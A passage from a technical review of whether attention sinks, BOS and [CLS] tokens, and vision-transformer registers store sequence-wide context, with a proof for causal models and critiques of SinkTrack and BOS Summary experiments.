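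Ruscio and colleagues measured the leak by fitting a separate average logit for every distance, then checking how much absolute position helped predict what was left. In Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was about 30 per cent of the variation for queries at positions 0 to 4, 8 per cent at positions 5 to 11 and less than 2 per cent after position 25. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B had similar profiles.

They then removed the causal mask, which gives every query the same number of terms in the denominator. For the first five positions, this reduced the effect by 62 per cent in Llama, 80 per cent in Qwen and 49 per cent in Mistral. They attribute this reduction to the denominator and the remaining effect to position information already in the residual stream. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding cut the remaining effect by 40 per cent in Llama.

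The split is less clean than these figures make it look. A head computes its logits before its own softmax, so only softmax denominators in earlier layers can affect them, through the residual stream. The reported shares are also inconsistent. For Mistral, 12 per cent of the effect remains without the mask when averaged over all heads, but at least about half remains in every layer when measured layer by layer. The concentration in the first few tokens is therefore better established than the size of either share.

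Position-zero heads don't seem to be the main route for this signal. When Ruscio and colleagues zeroed the 52 heads in Llama 3.2 1B that attend most to position zero, the leak fell by 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when they zeroed 52 random heads. A head that gives BOS nearly the same large weight at every query adds a steady bias, but its weight changes too little to be much use as a count.

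## Whether position zero can store the context of the whole sequence

Position zero can act as a store of context only if it receives information about the other tokens, later heads read that information, and the model's output depends on it. Later tokens attend to position zero so often that it would be a convenient place to keep a summary of the text, but a large attention weight shows only that heads attend to it, not that it contains such a summary.

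The fullest version of this proposal is in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, where Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) suggested that large vision transformers use some of their tokens to "store, process and retrieve" information about the whole picture. For language models, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, credit Clark and colleagues with the idea that BOS collects information about the sentence, but reject it for the first token because of the causal mask. Clark and colleagues studied BERT, which has no such mask, and even there their evidence on [SEP] counted against the idea. None of these papers reports a summary of the whole sequence at position zero in an ordinary causal language model, and a short proof shows that there can't be one.

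### The proof for causal models

Write $x^{(\ell)}$ for the residual-stream vector at position zero as it enters layer $\ell$, $N$ for the normalisation step and $F$ for the feed-forward block. Under a causal mask, position zero gives itself an attention weight of 1 in every head. Each head $h$ therefore outputs the token's own value, multiplied by the output matrix, and the layer as a whole computes

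$$y = x^{(\ell)} + \sum_h N\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)\, W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad x^{(\ell+1)} = y + F\big(N(y)\big).$$

No other token appears in either equation, so if $x^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the first token, $x^{(\ell+1)}$ does too. The starting vector $x^{(0)}$ depends only on the first token because it is that token's embedding, plus a position embedding in models such as GPT-2. By induction, the vector at position zero depends only on the first token in every layer. So do the keys and values at position zero, because each head computes them from that vector. The same argument holds for models that normalise at a different point, as long as they normalise each token separately.

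If BOS is always at position zero, its state in a given layer is the same for a recipe as for a legal contract. Without BOS, the state depends only on the first token, so "The cat sat down" and "The court has ruled" produce identical vectors at "The". A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens therefore allows at most 128,000 different states in that layer, or about 17 bits of information. The first token can still hint at the rest of the text, as "Dear" suggests a letter, but the later tokens don't affect the state.

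Generating more text doesn't help either, because later tokens can read the stored keys and values at position zero but not change them.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls the first token a "natural global anchor" because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend to none of them. Lee also says that attention never updates the first token, which is slightly too strong. As the equation for $y$ shows, every head adds the token's own value to its stream, which can change the vector a great deal but adds no information about the rest of the text.

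The proof assumes that tokens interact only through masked attention. Laitenberger and colleagues' GateSkip method breaks this assumption. It saves computation by scoring each token in each layer and letting the lowest-scoring tokens skip the layer. The cutoff depends on all the scores, so a later token could in principle affect whether position zero skips a layer. This is unlikely to matter much, because BOS had the highest average score of any token in their Llama model on three benchmarks.

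Laitenberger and colleagues see that high score as a reason to doubt that BOS is just a meaningless token that absorbs spare attention. But the score comes from a gate on what each layer writes into a token's own stream. The fixed state at BOS takes several layers to build, and Llama-2-7B stops working without its massive activations. A model would therefore need to keep the updates to BOS even if BOS held no context.

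### What [CLS] holds in BERT

In an encoder, the proof fails at its first step because [CLS] can attend to the whole input. From the second layer onwards, every other token can attend to [CLS] and use the information it has gathered. That information depends on the training objective.

BERT was originally trained to fill in masked words and to judge whether the second of two passages really followed the first. Only the second task uses the final [CLS] vector. The model can do this task well by collecting signs in that vector that the passages share a topic or continue one another, even if the vector leaves out most of what they say. It is therefore risky to treat [CLS] as a general summary of a text's meaning before fine-tuning.

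Fine-tuning usually attaches a small classifier to [CLS] and trains the whole model on a new task. The classifier sees only the [CLS] vector, so the model learns to put a summary there of what that task requires. If the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the summary may leave out the actors' names, because keeping them doesn't reduce the loss.

In both cases, the classifier reads [CLS] after the last layer, whereas under the storage proposal, other tokens read it during processing. One could test this by swapping the [CLS] vectors of two inputs halfway through the model. If the other tokens' outputs then changed to reflect the other input, [CLS] would be acting as a store.

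### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Darcet and colleagues found their candidates for storing context among the image patches, not at position zero. In the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer trained without labels, about 2.4 per cent of patches end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm patches emerge around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They are mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

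To find out what the patches contain, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on one vector at a time. The probes identified an ordinary patch's exact position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, but a high-norm patch's only 22.8 per cent of the time. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing the pixels, but they were better for recognising what the image shows. The table gives recognition accuracy in per cent on five image collections.

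| Vector given to the probe | ImageNet | Aircraft | Cars | Flowers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 59.5 | 97.1 |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show what model of aircraft is in the picture, so if a probe can usually identify the aircraft from that patch's vector, the information must have come from other patches. This is good evidence that the model writes global information into high-norm patches. The gap in probe accuracy between high-norm and ordinary patches is much smaller on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where ordinary patches also carry a lot of information about the whole image.

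Darcet and colleagues then trained models with extra tokens, called registers, that start out the same for every image and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's attention maps. With four registers, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. Its score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4, although OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images, did slightly worse on that test with registers.

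Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced high-norm patches to a few feed-forward neurons. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten of these neurons were in the layer where the patches emerge. The researchers could make almost any patch the high-norm one by copying these neurons' highest activation to it and setting the activation to zero elsewhere. They could also add a blank token to a trained model and move the high norm there, which gave the model a register without retraining.

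They repeated the ImageNet probe on a smaller DINOv2 model:

| Vector given to the probe | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 |
| Untrained register added afterwards | 84.5 |
| Register trained with the model | 83.1 |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3 |

The untrained register starts as a vector of zeros, so everything in it that identifies the image must come from other tokens. Its accuracy matches that of the high-norm patch it replaces. The storage location in these models is therefore almost arbitrary. It depends on where a few neurons are active, and position zero, which holds [CLS], is not a special location for storage.

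It is less certain that the model reads the information back. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures fell by about 20 per cent, so the model needs something these neurons produce. But Jiang and colleagues also state that a bias added to the attention step can replace the high-norm token. A constant bias contains no information about the image. If it works equally well, the model needs the token for its constant effect on attention, and the image information the probe finds there could be a by-product.

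A token can also absorb attention without storing anything. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed the registers of an image generator after the fifth of its 12 blocks. The probes identified the image's class with an accuracy of about 0.9 from some registers, about 0.4 from others, and only about 0.02 from those with the largest norms. In this model, the registers with moderate norms hold the information.

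In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' work on more models. They found that some patches in a mid-sized DINOv2 model received a lot of attention from [CLS] without having unusually large norms. High-norm patches also appeared in some small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones. So neither a large attention weight nor a large norm is a reliable sign that a token stores context, and each candidate token needs its own probe.

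Some models are now deliberately designed with tokens for storing global information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that processes several images together, using registers for each image to collect global information and exchange it across images. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points to a possible drawback. If [CLS] gets its global information from registers instead of directly from the patches, it may be harder to tell which part of the image a global feature came from.

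### Sinks later in the text

In a causal model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a later position can hold information about more of the text, but fewer positions can read it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, all 1,000 positions can read position zero, but it can hold information about only the first token. Position 499 can hold information about the first 500 tokens, and 501 positions can read it, including itself. The last position can hold information about the whole text, but no other position can read it until the model generates another token. If a model keeps a summary of a prompt for the answer that follows, the end of the prompt is a far better place for it than the beginning.

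*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) studies attention sinks at later positions, which vary with the text, and describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". A sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens (the "catch"), and its value vector then adds the same tag to each of them. Later layers can use the tag to treat the tokens as a group.

They prove that a two-layer model can use this mechanism to average the numbers that follow a [SEP] token. For the sequence 3, 1, [SEP], 0, 1, 2, the answer is 1. The model represents a number $x$ as the vector $(x, -1)$ and [SEP] as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large, and the logits in the first layer are dot products of these vectors. For a number after [SEP], the logit for [SEP] is $s$, and the logit for another number is the product of the two numbers plus 1, which is at most 7 here. With $s = 20$, each of the three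 numbers after [SEP] places more than 99.999 per cent of its attention on [SEP].

The value matrix drops the first entry of each vector and flips the sign of the second, so attending to [SEP] adds about 20 to a token's second entry. After the first layer, the vectors are approximately these:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| [SEP] | (0, −20) | (0, 0) |
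| 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 19) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 19) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 19) |

In the second layer, the last token attends to tokens with a large second entry. It divides its attention evenly among the last three and averages their first entries, which gives 1.

[SEP] is essential to this calculation but never holds the average or any of the numbers. It adds 20 whatever the numbers are. A sink can therefore help a model organise its context without storing it.

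The evidence from a trained model also concerns how sinks mark the tokens that attend to them. In Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, a head in layer 3 had two sinks in the example prompt. When the researchers projected the head's outputs onto their main directions of variation, the tokens were grouped by the sink they attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. The researchers did not test whether the sinks' own vectors contained the preceding text.

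Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model in ways that preserved or damaged these sinks. All the compressed models did about equally well on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, but those that had lost sinks benefited less from examples. The compression methods also changed many other things, so this result is only weak evidence of a link between sinks and learning from examples. Zhang and colleagues accept the older explanations for the sink at the first token, that it acts as a constant bias and as a way to switch heads off.

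### Global heads in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have no causal mask, so position zero could store context as [CLS] can. Heads in these models can also read a distant token directly. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, looked for such heads in LLaDA-8B. For each head, they measured the average distance between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. In every layer, they called the quarter of heads with the longest distances "global" and the quarter with the shortest "local". The ranking of heads was stable across 700 samples, with an average correlation of 0.94.

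They then tested the heads on artificial documents with masked words in the middle and evidence for those words at varying distances on both sides. The full model became less accurate as the evidence got farther away. Removing the global heads did more damage than removing the local ones, and the difference grew with distance. Strengthening the part of the global heads' output that the local heads didn't provide helped most when the evidence was far away.

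These results show that global heads help the model use distant context, but not that the context passes through position zero. Some of these heads could be position-zero heads, which also get high scores on Jeon and Ham's distance measure. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head that always attends to the first token has an average distance of about 500, while one that spreads its attention evenly has an average of about 333. The score alone can't identify position-zero heads, so one would have to check which distant tokens the global heads attend to.

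Research on sinks in diffusion language models gives little reason to expect these models to store a summary of the sequence at a fixed position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that sinks in LLaDA-8B often stay at one position for several rounds of unmasking and then vanish or move, although those in MMaDA-8B are mostly static. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) finds that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm of any token, and that replacing it with a dedicated token at a stable position improves performance. A small norm doesn't prove that a vector is empty, because normalisation can rescale it. But *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that hiding the main sinks during generation causes only minor losses, so if the sinks do hold a summary, generation depends little on it.

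### Putting context into BOS

In an ordinary causal model, BOS contains no context, but later tokens attend to it throughout generation. Researchers have tried to use that attention by putting information about the prompt at the BOS position.

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *SinkTrack*, first tried the most direct method, replacing the value vector of BOS with the average of the image or instruction features. The model collapsed and produced meaningless text. This would be expected if heads rely on the BOS value vector being small. With a small value vector, a head that gives BOS 95 per cent of its attention writes almost nothing. After the replacement, the same head would write the new vector into every token's stream.

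Blending the averaged vector with the existing BOS state worked better, but the researchers had to set the blending strength by hand. In their final method, BOS attends to the prompt's features in every fifth layer, while all other tokens follow the usual causal mask. They explain that BOS first gathers general information and can then retrieve more specific information in later layers. With a single averaged vector, BOS has only one key to attend to and can't select among features, so this explanation could only apply to the version that keeps every token's features. That version also did better on long dialogues.

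Among tests with image questions, Liu and colleagues report the largest gain on M3CoT, which tests multi-step reasoning. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) reran SinkTrack on M3CoT in *BOS Summary* and found no such gain. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and "CoT" is the ordinary model prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Liu: CoT | Liu: SinkTrack | Zhu: CoT | Zhu: SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
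| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.1 | 66.9 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 58.1 |

The two papers agree fairly well except on the ordinary Qwen model, which scored 19 points higher in the second. Zhu and colleagues required answers in a fixed format. In the first study, the ordinary model may have often reasoned correctly but given its answer in a form that the scoring missed. If so, most of SinkTrack's 22.8-point gain came from better formatting. Neither Gemma model gained more than about 1.5 points in either study.

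**Unmasking one row.** Zhu and colleagues take a simpler approach, in which BOS collects the summary itself. While the model processes the prompt, they lift the causal mask for BOS in one layer, so that BOS can attend to the entire prompt. Every other token keeps its usual mask, and so does BOS in all other layers. If $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the weighted average at BOS changes from

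$$v_0 \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_{0,j}\, v_j .$$

The new information reaches other tokens from the next layer onwards, through the keys and values that the model computes from the changed BOS state. The method needs no training and adds almost no computation. In a similar experiment, Yoo and colleagues relaxed the mask for the sink in models for video and sound, but this change alone improved accuracy only marginally.

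Zhu and colleagues measured whether BOS had become specific to the input in two Qwen models for images and text. Without the change, the BOS vector was nearly the same for every input, as the proof requires. With it, the vector varied about as much as an ordinary token's, or more. For each of 500 inputs, they also averaged the other tokens' vectors in the unmodified model and checked whether the modified model's BOS vector was closer to that average than to the averages for the other 499 inputs. At the best layer, this was true for 68 per cent of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2 per cent expected by chance. The rates fell in late layers.

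This shows that information about the prompt has entered BOS, but it doesn't measure how much. Picking out one input among 500 takes only about 9 bits. The new BOS output is also a weighted average over the same tokens, so it partly resembles their plain average by construction. A vector could pass this test without containing details such as the colour of a car in the picture.

Attention to BOS fell after the change, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of that attention moved to the image in the Gemma models, and to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. Position zero normally stands out because its attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens. BOS loses this distinction if the mask is lifted before the massive activation forms, which may be why it becomes a weaker sink.

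The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on four text-only tests. ZeroTuning adjusts how much attention the first token receives. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for QuAC, where they measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Test | Direct answer | CoT | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading) | 83.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
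| LogiQA (logic) | 42.7 | 42.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 31.8 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| QuAC (dialogue) | 51.6 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Average | 52.4 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

BOS Summary's average is 3.6 points above that of the next-best method. Much of this lead comes from avoiding the losses that step-by-step prompting causes on RACE and QuAC. If we average the best score from the other four methods on each test, we get 60.3, and the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. On image questions, BOS Summary had the highest accuracy for all four models on M3CoT and on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, it came first for only one of the four.

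The comparison also favours BOS Summary somewhat. For each combination of model and test, Zhu and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to choose the layer where they lifted the mask. They tuned ZeroTuning the same way but used SinkTrack with fixed settings. On LogiQA, BOS Summary's score typically varied by about 3 points between runs, which is close to the size of its lead on that test.

Fine-tuning gave more consistent results. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LogiQA and RACE, with and without the open row, and the versions with it did better in all six comparisons. The largest difference was 3.1 points on LogiQA, or 20 of 651 questions. They trained each version only once, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance.

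Even where the gains are real, they may not come from later tokens using a stored summary. When BOS takes less attention, more goes to the prompt itself. The open row also makes the model partly bidirectional, because tokens near the start of the prompt can now get information about its end through BOS. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the effect of the stored information from that of the shift in attention. One way to separate them would be to give BOS the summary of a different prompt. If the benefit came only from the weaker sink, the wrong summary should help about as much as the right one.

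These interventions show that BOS can carry context to later tokens when someone changes the model to put context there. They are not evidence that unmodified causal models do this, because the mask prevents BOS from receiving any context to pass on.
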